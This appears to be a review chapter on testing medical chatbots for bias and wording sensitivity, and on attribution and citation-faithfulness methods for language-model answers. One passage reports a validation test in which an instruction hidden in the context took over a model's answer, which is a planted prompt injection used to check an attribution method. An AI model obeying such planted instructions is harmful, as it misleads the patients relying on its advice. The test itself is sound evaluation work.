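Other experiments add a fact about the patient instead of changing how the message is written. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 emergency cases without social details. The researchers made 23 further copies of each, adding a label such as a race, an income level or "unhoused". Nine other models then answered four multiple-choice questions about every copy. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the version in *Nature Medicine* (2025) had 1,000 cases, 32 patient backgrounds and more than 1.7 million outputs.

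In both versions, the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and no further testing more often for low-income ones. The largest effects concerned mental health. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, summarising the published results, reports that the models recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups. Other effects were tiny. In the 2024 version, labelling a patient as Black, Native American, unhoused or transgender added fewer than two urgent ratings per hundred. Even a difference that small can be statistically significant with hundreds of thousands of answers. Instructions meant to reduce bias helped in 67% of GPT-4o's cases, according to UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*.

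In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) ran a paired experiment on a health chatbot already in public use. They wrote 60 cases and sent each in 16 versions, which combined the patient's race (Black or white) and sex with the presence or absence of an obstacle to getting care and of a comment from friends or family, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". In cases where doctors considered two neighbouring levels of urgency acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with such a comment and in 8 of 240 without one. A remark like the sister's about ibuprofen can therefore affect a real product's advice. However, 30 of the 32 shifted recommendations were still acceptable, and the comments had no significant effect in cases with only one right answer.

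Race and sex had no significant effect either, but the experiment could have missed a large one. The chatbot answered each version only once. It underestimated the urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, but the true difference could be anywhere from 8 percentage points in Black patients' favour to 14 percentage points against them.

An edit's effect can also depend on whether the conversation includes the model's earlier answer. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5 how strongly they would prioritise each of two patients for a treatment. Person A had an 85% chance of success and Person B a slightly lower one. Either would gain about 20 quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length and quality of life. The researchers then asked again, adding one sentence that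 contrasted the two patients, for example by income. They did this both with and without the model's first answer in the conversation.

In 16 of the 32 combinations of four models and eight attributes, the added sentence had a significantly different effect in the two setups. Seeing the first answer moved the recommendation further towards Person B in 11 of these and less far in 5. When the models could see the first answer, all four moved towards B if B was a caregiver, a parent or from a lower-income background, and they tended to move towards A if B was the older patient. Sex made no meaningful difference in any model. A chatbot might therefore respond differently to a detail a patient adds in a second message than to the same detail in the first.

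Gibson and colleagues needed only 20 runs per combination because the models output a probability instead of a yes or no. In a pilot, these probabilities varied so little that 20 runs gave a margin of error of 0.010 to 0.014 for the attributes with the largest effects. However, a model that outputs a probability of 0.6 for one patient would not necessarily pick that patient in 60% of runs.

### How coding the answers affects the result

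Ramaswamy and colleagues avoided having to code free text by making ChatGPT Health end each reply with one letter, from A for monitoring at home to D for going to the emergency department now. By this measure, it underestimated the urgency in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested several GPT, Claude and Gemini models to see how much such results depend on the format. On an asthma case of their own, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it answered in free text. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25, while two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

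The result reversed when Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the original cases. On the four emergency cases, six models underestimated the urgency in 17% of responses to the original prompt, which required a letter. When the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might put them, the models underestimated the urgency in 50% of free-text responses and 21% of responses where a letter was required. All the free-text failures advised the patient to see a doctor the same day, which the coders scored as C, "within 24 to 48 hours", instead of D. Sixty percent of the free-text replies made emergency care conditional on something the patient should check or report, which a single letter can't express.

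In any experiment where a program codes the replies, the program may record a change in advice when the model has only changed how it hedges. This could happen if an anxious message draws a longer reply with more conditions attached. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two models to code replies, and the models disagreed on 11.5% of the free-text replies to reworded cases. Comparing a sample of the codes with a doctor's reading helps, especially if the doctor doesn't know which version of the message each reply answers.

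### Edits that change more than one thing

A paired experiment identifies the effect of everything the researcher changed, which may be more than intended. In one sample message from *The Medium is the Message*, a 21-year-old woman describes a seizure, her boyfriend's help, and a nurse practitioner who did not believe her. The gender-swapped version makes the patient a man, but it also changes the boyfriend to a girlfriend and the nurse practitioner from a woman to a man. If the advice changed, any of these changes could be the reason.

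Changes of tone are even harder to isolate. In the uncertain version of one message, "I've developed a rash" becomes "I think I've developed a rash", which a doctor could reasonably take as weaker evidence of a rash. The instructions for colourful language were to use words such as "really" and "very", which can make a symptom sound more severe, and the edit lengthened the average cancer question from 115 to 132 words. The typos look unnatural because they add random letters, as in "feWw" and "somekthing", whereas a person with limited English would be more likely to misspell a word as it sounds. The finding that such typos destabilise advice may therefore not apply to the mistakes patients make.

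The template in the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* adds the word "Black" for Black patients but no word for white patients, so the comparison mixes the effect of race with the effect of mentioning race at all.

Even careful rewording can change what a message means. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a model to reword 60 cases without adding or removing any facts. A doctor who checked the results judged that eight had changed the content or its urgency, and the researchers replaced them.

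Control edits can also help rule out other explanations for a shift. Gibson and colleagues tried adding an irrelevant detail about the case number, adding a sentence saying there was no new clinical information, and repeating the question word for word. None of these changed the recommendation, so asking again could not explain the shifts. When they gave the favoured attribute to Person A instead of Person B, the recommendation tended to shift towards Person A.

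### When the answer should change

A fair evaluation also needs edits that should change the advice, because a chatbot that gave everybody the same advice would pass every test in which the edit should make no difference. In the knee example, removing the mention of warfarin should change the advice, but removing the mention of the sister should not. Changing the woman's age from 58 to 28 arguably should have some effect, because stomach bleeding from ibuprofen becomes more common with age. Sex can also matter for medical reasons rather than because of bias. For example, a doctor who sees a young woman with pain in the lower abdomen will consider pregnancy.

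Changing a patient's sex in a message can change the correct advice, so in *The Medium is the Message* Gourabathina and colleagues left out conditions tied to one sex, such as ovarian and prostate cancer. For other conditions, it can still be unclear whether sex should affect the advice. In one of their sample Reddit messages, a 55-year-old woman with heart flutters asks when she would need medicine to prevent a stroke. She is worried about atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat for which doctors have long used a stroke risk score that adds a point for being female. European guidelines dropped that point in 2024, so whether the advice should change if she were a man depends on which guideline the chatbot should follow.

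What counts as a fault is the part of the shift that medicine does not justify:

unwarranted effect = change in the model's advice − change that the clinical evidence supports

The second term requires clinicians to judge both versions of a message, which few studies arrange. Without those judgments, some demographic results are ambiguous. Homelessness could be a reason to ask about a patient's mental health, for example, whereas a high income is no medical reason for a CT scan. Gibson and colleagues largely avoided the problem by stating each patient's chance of success and expected benefit, so age had little further medical relevance. Whether a caregiver should get priority is then a moral question.

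Adding normal test results to a patient's message can improve a chatbot's response in one case and make it dangerous in another. When Ramaswamy and colleagues described a mild sore throat without test results, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 13 of 16 responses. When they added a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count, it correctly advised monitoring at home in all 16. They also tested a message from a 27-year-old man with suicidal thoughts. Without test results, a banner offering crisis support appeared in all 16 responses. With normal blood results added, it appeared in none, although normal blood tests do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous.

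### From an average shift to one patient's answer

A difference of 16 to 0 is far too large to be chance, so something in the longer message stopped the banner from appearing. The experiment doesn't show which part was responsible, because the longer template added vital signs, examination findings and a sentence about results arriving in the patient portal, as well as the blood results. In another suicidal-thoughts scenario, the longer version increased the banner's frequency from 7 of 16 responses to 16 of 16. The banner may depend on the language model, a separate safety filter or both, and outsiders can observe only the combined effect.

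The mechanism is just as uncertain when only the model is involved. If a model recommends less care when a message is typed in lower case, the reason could be that the words split into different tokens, that the message resembles casual posts from the training data, or that the model has inferred something about the writer's age or education. Further edits, such as stating the writer's age and education in both versions, can narrow the possibilities. Testing directly whether an inferred trait causes the effect requires changing the model's internal representation of that trait, which outsiders cannot do with a closed model.

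An average shift also does not show which patients were affected. If lower-case typing reduced the share of replies recommending a visit from 60% to 53%, 47 patients in 100 would receive no such recommendation instead of 40. The probability of necessity, calculated as for the warfarin warning and under the same assumption, would then be 7 out of 47, or about 15%. A patient among the 47 who asked why the chatbot had not recommended a visit could learn only that there was a 15% chance that her typing was the cause, and even that figure assumes that her message resembles the average one in the study.

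## Scoring which parts of the input produced one answer

Averages over many messages can't explain the answer one patient received. Attribution scores are meant to, and most methods calculate them by removing parts of the input and recomputing the probability of the original answer. Each removal takes one forward pass, a single run over the whole text that gives the probability of every token in it. This is much faster than generating a new answer, so testing a few dozen removals is practical even for one reply.

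### Sharing credit between two leaflets

The simplest score, leave-one-out, is the drop in the output when one feature is missing. Let v(S) be the output when the model receives only the features in the set S, and let N be the set of all features. Then

leave-one-out score of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

For the knee question, the features are the two leaflets and the output is the probability of advice against ibuprofen. That probability is 0.90 with both leaflets, 0.90 with either one alone and 0.40 with neither, so the answer is overdetermined. Removing one leaflet doesn't change the probability, so each leaflet scores 0.90 − 0.90 = 0.

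To calculate Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, add the features one at a time, note how much each raises the output when it joins, and average over every possible order. For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that lacks i, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Two leaflets have only two orders. If the warfarin leaflet comes first, it raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.90, a gain of 0.50, and the ibuprofen leaflet then adds nothing. In the other order the gains swap. Each leaflet therefore gets (0.50 + 0) / 2 = 0.25.

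A pharmacist who looks after the leaflet library can use the zeros. They mean that deleting either leaflet, with nothing else changed, would leave the advice as it is. The scores of 0.25 are harder to act on, because the same number can arise in situations that call for opposite decisions:

| | Either leaflet is enough | Both are needed | Each adds its part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
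| With one, whichever it is | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| With both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The pharmacist can safely drop one leaflet if either is enough, but loses the whole benefit by doing so if both are needed. Shapley values can't distinguish these cases, but the four probabilities needed to calculate them can.

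For n features there are 2ⁿ sets to measure, which means 32 for five passages and over a thousand for ten sentences. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which applies Shapley values to retrieved documents, notes that exact calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents. It also says that treating the documents as independent is unrealistic, because documents fetched for the same question tend to overlap, as the leaflets do.

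Randomness can also make the scores add up to the wrong total. Shapley values should sum to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that they may not when the model writes a new answer each time the formula calls for the same set of features. The formula adds a set's value in one place and subtracts it in another, and the two don't cancel if they come from different answers. Storing the first result for each set and reusing it restores the sum but doesn't remove the noise, because an unusual first answer then affects every score that depends on that set.

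Comparing new answers also requires a judge, while rescoring the original words does not. *MaxShapley* (2025), a study of how to credit sources in AI search, found that a judging model can give different scores to regenerated answers that mean nearly the same thing.

### Estimating scores from random removals

For longer inputs, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate the scores from a small sample of removals:

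1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences, and choose the part of the answer to explain.
2. Keep or drop each source at random with equal chance, and compute the probability p of the chosen words. Do this 32 to 256 times.
3. Convert each p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and so suits a linear model better than a probability does.
4. Fit log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d, where vᵢ is 1 if source i was present and 0 if not. The weights w are the scores.

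The fitting procedure, called LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This works because a sentence in an answer usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, 32 forward passes were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on news summaries and two question-answering datasets with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Even with 32 removals, it matched or beat leave-one-out and scores based on gradients, attention or text similarity. In their most convincing check, they planted the cause themselves by hiding in the context an instruction that took over the model's answer. ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

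A linear model suits a planted instruction, which acts alone, but the leaflets interact. If we treat their probabilities as those of the sentence the chatbot wrote, and fit the linear model to all four combinations without the penalty, each leaflet gets a weight of 1.30. The fitted model predicts a probability of 0.95 with both leaflets, 0.82 with one and 0.56 with neither, whereas the true figures are 0.90, 0.90 and 0.40. The weights would also have been 1.30 each if both leaflets had been necessary.

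ContextCite chooses its removals without regard to earlier results. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, save passes by choosing each removal in light of the previous ones. A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines without wasting too many coins on the others. In their method, CAMAB, each source is a machine, and the payout of a set S is the average log-probability of the T tokens in the original answer:

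V(S) = (1/T) Σₜ log P(rₜ | question, S, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

CAMAB also assumes a linear model but maintains a probability distribution over the weights. In each round, it draws one set of weights from this distribution, keeps only the sources whose drawn weight is positive, measures the reward and updates the distribution. It still tries sources with uncertain weights now and then, but soon stops trying those that are clearly useless.

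In all six comparisons on two question-answering datasets, the sentences CAMAB ranked highest using 40 passes per answer mattered more to the answer than those SHAP ranked highest using 60, though sometimes only slightly. The two methods differed little on news summaries. Pan and colleagues warn that CAMAB's search can settle on a poor solution. This seems likely to happen with overdetermination, because once both leaflets look useful, the search will seldom remove them together, and only removing both reveals their effect.

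*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calculates exact Shapley values for single tokens by changing what the values measure. For every token in the context, the method stores a numerical representation of the words before it. To explain a token in the answer, it finds the context tokens whose preceding words are most similar to the answer so far. The output v(S) is 1 if a vote among the nearest matches in S gives the token that the chatbot wrote, and 0 otherwise. Because this function is simple, the computing time grows at most with the square of the context's length, instead of doubling with every added token.

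The result describes the lookup exactly, but the lookup may work quite differently from the language model. The lookup also relies on exact token matches, so if a leaflet warns of "haemorrhage" and the chatbot writes "bleeding", the leaflet's word may get no credit.

For 92.5% of marked phrases in one dataset, TokenShapley picked the passage that people had labelled as the phrase's source, against 83.9% for a method based on similarity alone. Matching these labels doesn't show that the passage influenced the model. In a removal test on news summaries, TokenShapley did worse than ContextCite with 64 removals but better than ContextCite with 8.

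### Gradients and a failed check

Integrated Gradients adds up gradients, the output's local rates of change, between a blank baseline x₀ and the real input x. For an output f, the score of input i is

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x₀,ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x₀ + α(x − x₀)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The software moves from the baseline to the real input in equal steps and computes the gradient at each one. It then averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline. Computing each gradient takes a forward and a backward pass through the model, so the method requires the model's weights.

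The leaflets show why a single gradient isn't enough. Suppose each leaflet could fade in gradually, with strengths a and b running from 0 to 1, and the probability of the advice were 0.40 + 0.50(a + b − ab), which matches all four known values. With both leaflets at full strength, the gradient for either one is 0.50 × (1 − 1) = 0, the same as its leave-one-out score. If both fade in together, the gradient at strength α is 0.50 × (1 − α), which averages 0.25 as α goes from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients uses this average, so it gives each leaflet a score of 0.25, the same as its Shapley value.

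A leaflet can't really be half present in the input. For a language model, the path runs between the lists of numbers that represent tokens, and most points on it don't correspond to any text.

If the function is smooth enough, Integrated Gradients should be complete, meaning that its scores add up to f(x) − f(x₀). Nguyen checked this on OLMoE-1B-7B, the model used in the test of the generated prefix. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, a common design among today's large models. Some of its layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

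The error, measured as a share of the change in output, should shrink as the steps get finer. But over 60 questions, the median error was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Nguyen traced most of the problem to the router. As the input moves along the path, the router switches experts, which causes jumps in the output that the gradients don't capture. When the experts were fixed to those chosen for the real input, the median error fell from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200. The same code was almost exact on a linear model, so a programming error is unlikely.

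Rankings from the incomplete scores were still useful. Revealing tokens in the order of their scores restored the output faster than a random order for 78% of the answer tokens tested, and removing them in that order did even better. The error in the scores' total was only weakly correlated with how well they ranked the tokens on these tests (about −0.2 to −0.3). On such a model, a claim like "warfarin accounts for 40% of the answer" would have no basis, even if warfarin were ranked correctly.

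### Attention weights

Attention weights are numbers that a language model already computes as it writes. For each new token, hundreds of components called attention heads each distribute a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens, and these weights determine how much information the head takes from each one. Averaging the weights over all heads gives each earlier token a score with almost no extra computation.

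However, a head can attend to information that later parts of the model don't use. In the ContextCite tests, average attention did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini, and without removal tests nobody would have known which model to trust it on. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example of how averaging can go wrong. A model was asked about the shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. One head attended mostly to the three field-goal distances, but two others attended mostly to unrelated parts of the report, and an average combines all of them.

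Their method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head:

score of source s = Σₕ θₕ × (attention from head h to s)

The coefficients θ are those that best predict the effects of real removals. Learning them takes about 64,000 forward passes but is needed only once for each model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half as long as one forward pass. The scores are about as accurate as those from a linear model fitted to many removals of that answer's own sources. Attention can thus be good evidence once someone has calibrated it against removals on the same model.

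### Following influence through the answer

When ContextCite scores the second half of an answer, it keeps the first half fixed. The first half still contains the word "warfarin", so the phrase "because together they raise your risk of bleeding" may seem not to depend on the patient's mention of the drug.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a method called CAGE. It uses another method, such as Integrated Gradients or leave-one-out, to score the influence of every earlier token or sentence on every later one. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the influences on each generated piece add up to 1. The pieces of text and the arrows between them form a graph. (The same name is in use for graphs of a model's internal features, which are a different technique.) Suppose that two parts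 of the message matter, and that the scaled scores are as follows:

| Influence on | Mention of warfarin | Question about ibuprofen | "Avoid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Avoid" | 0.7 | 0.3 | – |
| "ibuprofen" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A method that looks only at direct influence reports 0.1 and 0.3 for the word "ibuprofen", so the mention of warfarin seems to be the weaker of the two. CAGE also counts the route through "Avoid". It multiplies the scores along each path and adds up the paths, so the mention of warfarin gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.52 and the question gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.48. With all the direct influences in a matrix A, and I the identity matrix, the sum over paths of every length is

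Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

The series ends by itself because influence only runs forward in the text.

Walker and Ewetz added CAGE to five existing methods and tested it on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. CAGE improved the result in all 80 comparisons where they removed sentences in order of their scores, by an average of 11% on two text datasets and 16% on arithmetic problems. For each arithmetic problem, they also measured how many of the sentences needed to solve it got roughly an equal share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. The irrelevant sentences in those problems read "Unrelated sentence.", so they were much easier to ignore than an irrelevant detail in a health question, such as a sister's opinion of ibuprofen. The comparisons also left out ContextCite and other fitted models.

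Dropping negative scores can hide information that matters in medical use. If the sister's recommendation made the word "Avoid" less likely, CAGE records that negative influence as zero. A doctor reading the scores would not learn that the chatbot gave its warning in spite of the remark. However, Walker and Ewetz report that keeping negative scores made the results considerably worse, because positive and negative values cancel out or grow uncontrollably as they pass through the graph.

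### Cost and access

| Method | Work for one answer | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One forward pass per feature | Token probabilities |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ passes for n features | Token probabilities, or new answers and a judge |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 passes | Token probabilities |
| CAMAB | 20 to 60 passes in the main tests | Token probabilities |
| TokenShapley | A search through the context for each answer token | Numerical representations of the text |
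| Integrated Gradients | Dozens to hundreds of forward and backward passes per token | The model's weights |
| AT2 | Less than one pass, after training | Attention weights |
| CAGE | Another method's work, repeated for each piece of the answer | Whatever that method requires |

Many commercial services supply token probabilities, but some don't, and a patient using an ordinary chat window sees none. The method that needs the least computation also depends on the length of the context. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) points out that ContextCite's 32 passes save work only when there are more than 32 sentences to score. For two short leaflet passages, leave-one-out on every sentence would probably take less computation, and so would testing the two passages separately and together.

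### Two tests that can disagree

Researchers mostly judge attribution scores by two tests, both of which Cohen-Wang and colleagues used for ContextCite. One removes the k sources with the highest scores and measures how far the log-probability of the answer falls:

top-k drop = log p(answer | all sources) − log p(answer | all but the top k)

A larger drop means the method found sources that mattered more. The other test, the linear datamodeling score, removes random sets of sources, using different sets from those used to calculate the scores. For each set, it adds up the scores of the remaining sources and treats the sum as a prediction. The result is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities of the answer, where 1 means both are in the same order.

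A method can do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose the chatbot also retrieved a general page about painkillers, which raises the probability of the advice by 0.05 whatever else is present. The probability is still 0.90 with all three documents, but it falls to 0.85 without the page, 0.40 without the two leaflets and 0.35 with no documents.

| | Leave-one-out | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
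| Scores (warfarin leaflet, ibuprofen leaflet, page) | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.05 |
| Probability after removing the top source | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Probability after removing the top two | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Correlation over all eight combinations | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Leave-one-out performs better than Shapley values when the test removes one source, because it was designed to find the source whose removal alone has the largest effect. Shapley values perform better when the test removes two sources, and they better predict the effect of removing sources at random, because they take into account the effect each source has when another is missing.

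Real comparisons show similar reversals. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tests four methods on Qwen 3 8B, using questions about Wikipedia articles. Removing TokenShapley's top five sources lowered the log-probability by 140, compared with 120 for ContextCite's top five, but on the correlation test TokenShapley scored 0.56 and ContextCite 0.96. Trinh and colleagues argue that each test favours methods built on the same principle. ContextCite fits a linear model to random removals, and the correlation test checks a linear prediction of random removals, so ContextCite's high score is partly a result of its design.

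Both tests also depend entirely on removal, so neither reveals much about a passage whose content the model already knows from training.

Some evaluations compare scores with human judgment instead. Pan and colleagues used 200 questions for which people had marked the supporting sentences. CAMAB ranked a marked sentence first for 78% of the questions, and SHAP did so for 68%. That makes CAMAB's rankings more plausible, though not necessarily more faithful.

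### Scores on medical text

There is little evidence from medicine, and much of it concerns models that choose a label instead of writing an answer. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) scored individual words in case descriptions that a small model sorted into emergencies and non-emergencies. LIME and KernelSHAP, which like ContextCite fit a simple model to the results of many removals, consistently beat leave-one-out.

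When the model was given only the top-ranked words, it produced a higher probability than for the whole description, by 0.12 with the best method. The paper concludes that filler and distracting sentences had made the model less certain. Another possible reason is that a bare list of alarming words is a strange input, and the model reacts to it more strongly than to any real description.

*Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026) used LIME to make 500 versions of a short note about a woman with diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease. One version began "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes, chronic disease." Doctors don't write like this, so the model's output for that version is weak evidence of how it handles real notes. Removing whole statements, such as "history of chronic kidney disease", would at least leave readable text.

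The same paper criticizes the high scores given to uninformative tokens such as underscores, "and" and "no". The criticism is fair for underscores, but "no" can matter, because "no chest pain" and "chest pain" call for very different care. Still, "no" tells a reader little by itself, which is another reason to score clinical concepts instead of single words.

Other medical work uses the same terms for different tasks. *Integrating Confidence, Difficulty, and Language Model Calibration for Better Explainability* applies Integrated Gradients to a model that assigns codes to clinical documents. *heiDS at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (2025) describes a system that answers patients' questions from clinical notes, but it uses "attribution" to mean linking each claim to evidence that supports it, whether or not that evidence influenced the model.

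*Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, a study of predicting deaths in intensive care after a brain haemorrhage, compared SHAP scores for 18 clinical features with a language model's ranking of the same features. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.47 across four prompts, and only the highest was statistically significant. Even a strong correlation would not have shown which features the model used to produce its answers.

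### Using a ranking

Suppose a method ranks the woman's age first among the parts of her message that made "Avoid ibuprofen while you take warfarin" probable. Her doctor can then start by changing or deleting "58" and generating new replies. This could avoid a lot of testing if the input also includes a long conversation and several years of medical records.

The ranking can't show whether her age mattered by itself or only together with the mention of warfarin. Testing every pair of 20 features takes 190 further experiments. The correlations between CAMAB's estimated weights are weak evidence about how sources combine, although Pan and colleagues suggest that CAMAB detects such combinations through them. The matrix behind these correlations records which sources the search kept together, and the measured probabilities affect it only by influencing which sets the search tries next.

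The doctor also has to judge whether age should have influenced the answer as much as it did, because the score could be the same whether the model weighed the patient's age as a good clinician would or applied a crude cut-off.

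## Tracing an answer to its sources

A patient is more likely to see a citation than an attribution score. Suppose the chatbot puts a link to the warfarin leaflet after its warning about ibuprofen. The link is worthless if the leaflet doesn't exist or doesn't contain the warning, and the patient can check both by opening it. But even if the warning is there, reading the leaflet won't show whether it caused the chatbot to write the sentence.

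In the knee example, 90 of 100 replies warn against ibuprofen when the model is given both leaflets, and 40 of 100 do when it is given neither. If the leaflets never suppress a warning, 40 of those 90 warnings (44%) would have appeared without them, presumably from the model's stored knowledge. All 90 can link to the same leaflet, which supports every one. The model may still have used the leaflets in some of the 40 cases, even though it didn't need them.

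Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and it had a causal effect on the statement. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) Support and cause can come apart in both directions:

| Sentence linked to the warfarin leaflet | Leaflet supports it | Leaflet helped cause it |
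|---|---|---|
| The warning, which the model took from the leaflet | Yes | Yes |
| The warning, which the model recalled without using the leaflet | Yes | No |
| "Paracetamol is usually a safer choice", added because the leaflet ruled out ibuprofen | No | Yes |
| "Gentle exercise often helps", recalled from training | No | No |

### What counts as support

The usual test of whether sources support an answer comes from Attributable to Identified Sources, a standard that Hannah Rashkin and colleagues proposed in 2021. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes the test as giving a sentence a 1 if it follows from its cited passages taken together and a 0 if it doesn't. Later versions use a program trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and also check whether each individual citation is relevant.

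Xu and colleagues object that this test checks only the cited passages. If the chatbot retrieved the official leaflet but cites a blog that repeats the warning, the citation still gets full marks. A passage that supports half of a sentence can get the lowest mark for relevance even when the search found nothing better. CiteEval therefore rates citations from 1 to 5 based on the user's question, the rest of the answer and everything the system retrieved.

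To build a benchmark, three people assessed every sentence in 1,200 answers from four models. They first sorted the sentences by origin: 87.0% came from retrieved passages, 9.3% from earlier parts of the answer, 3.1% from the model's stored knowledge and 0.6% from the user's question. They then marked citations to add or delete and rated the result, and 62% of the ratings were 5. An automatic version of CiteEval correlated at 0.73 with the human ratings of single sentences, compared with 0.42 for the best automatic version of the 2021 standard. Part of this gain comes from using a stronger model as judge, since a simpler support test run on the same model, GPT-4o, reached 0.61.

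Sorting facts by origin does not show what caused them to appear in the answer. Xu and colleagues assign a fact to stored knowledge only when it appears nowhere in the passages, the question or the earlier answer. By that rule, all 90 ibuprofen warnings come from retrieval, including the 40 that would have appeared without the leaflet. CiteEval also leaves sentences from stored knowledge unrated, because no retrieved passage could have been the right citation for them. That is fair to the citation system, but the score would leave out the sentence about paracetamol, which is the one the patient cannot check.

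### Audits of medical references

Chatbots have often invented references. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on patient information, reports that chatbots cited articles and books that do not exist and often named no sources unless asked. Invented references are easy to detect, but it takes more work to find links to real documents that don't support the claim. SourceCheckup, published by Kevin Wu and colleagues in *Nature Communications* in 2025, used a language model to compare medical answers with the web pages they cited. According to a later summary in *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), half or more of the responses were not fully supported.

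Zhang and colleagues gave the models an easier task and used a stricter check. They took four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, had a model write 222 questions answerable from the guidelines, and gave fourteen models the same retrieved sections. Each model had to follow every claim with a word-for-word quote. A program checked that the quote appeared in the section. A judging model, which saw only the question, the claim and its quotes, decided whether the quotes covered every point in the claim. On 70 cases, its decisions closely matched those of two human annotators.

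The best performer, GPT-5-mini, gave a genuine and fully sufficient quote for 78.3% of its claims. Claude Opus 5 attached genuine quotes to 98.0% of its claims, but only 37.1% had full support. Most of the shortfall came from claims that included details missing from the quotes. In one answer, Opus advised low-dose aspirin "from 12 weeks' gestation" to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. The quote gave the dose but no starting date.

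When the judge searched the guideline sections that Opus had received, it found the missing evidence for many of these claims, and the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' claims are grounded in the sections but their quotes are too short. They may be right, but the search shows only that the evidence was available. Advice about aspirin in pregnancy is common in medical writing, so a model could give the starting date without taking it from the guideline.

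Other audits report very different rates of full support:

| Audit | What the judge compared with the claim | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The quotes alone | 34% to 79% of quoted claims, depending on the model |
| *OpenBioRQ* | Title and abstract of the cited paper | 4% to 41% of real citations, depending on the model |
| *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* | Abstract of the cited paper | 53% of 200 claims |
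| Ekenci and Altan | The cited source | 80% of sources in 2024, 86% in 2026 |

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) put open research questions in biomedicine to three models. Almost all the papers that Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 cited exist, but only 30% and 41% of these citations, respectively, fully supported the claim. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) checked a system for rare diseases that builds its answers from a database of published findings. The percentages in the table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Some of the differences probably reflect how much text the judge could read, because a paper may well contain a finding that its abstract leaves out.

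The test used to judge whether a source supports a claim matters as much. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* also reports that 99% of the claims were not contradicted by their sources. This doesn't show that the sources supported the claims, since a leaflet about knee exercises wouldn't contradict a warning about warfarin either.

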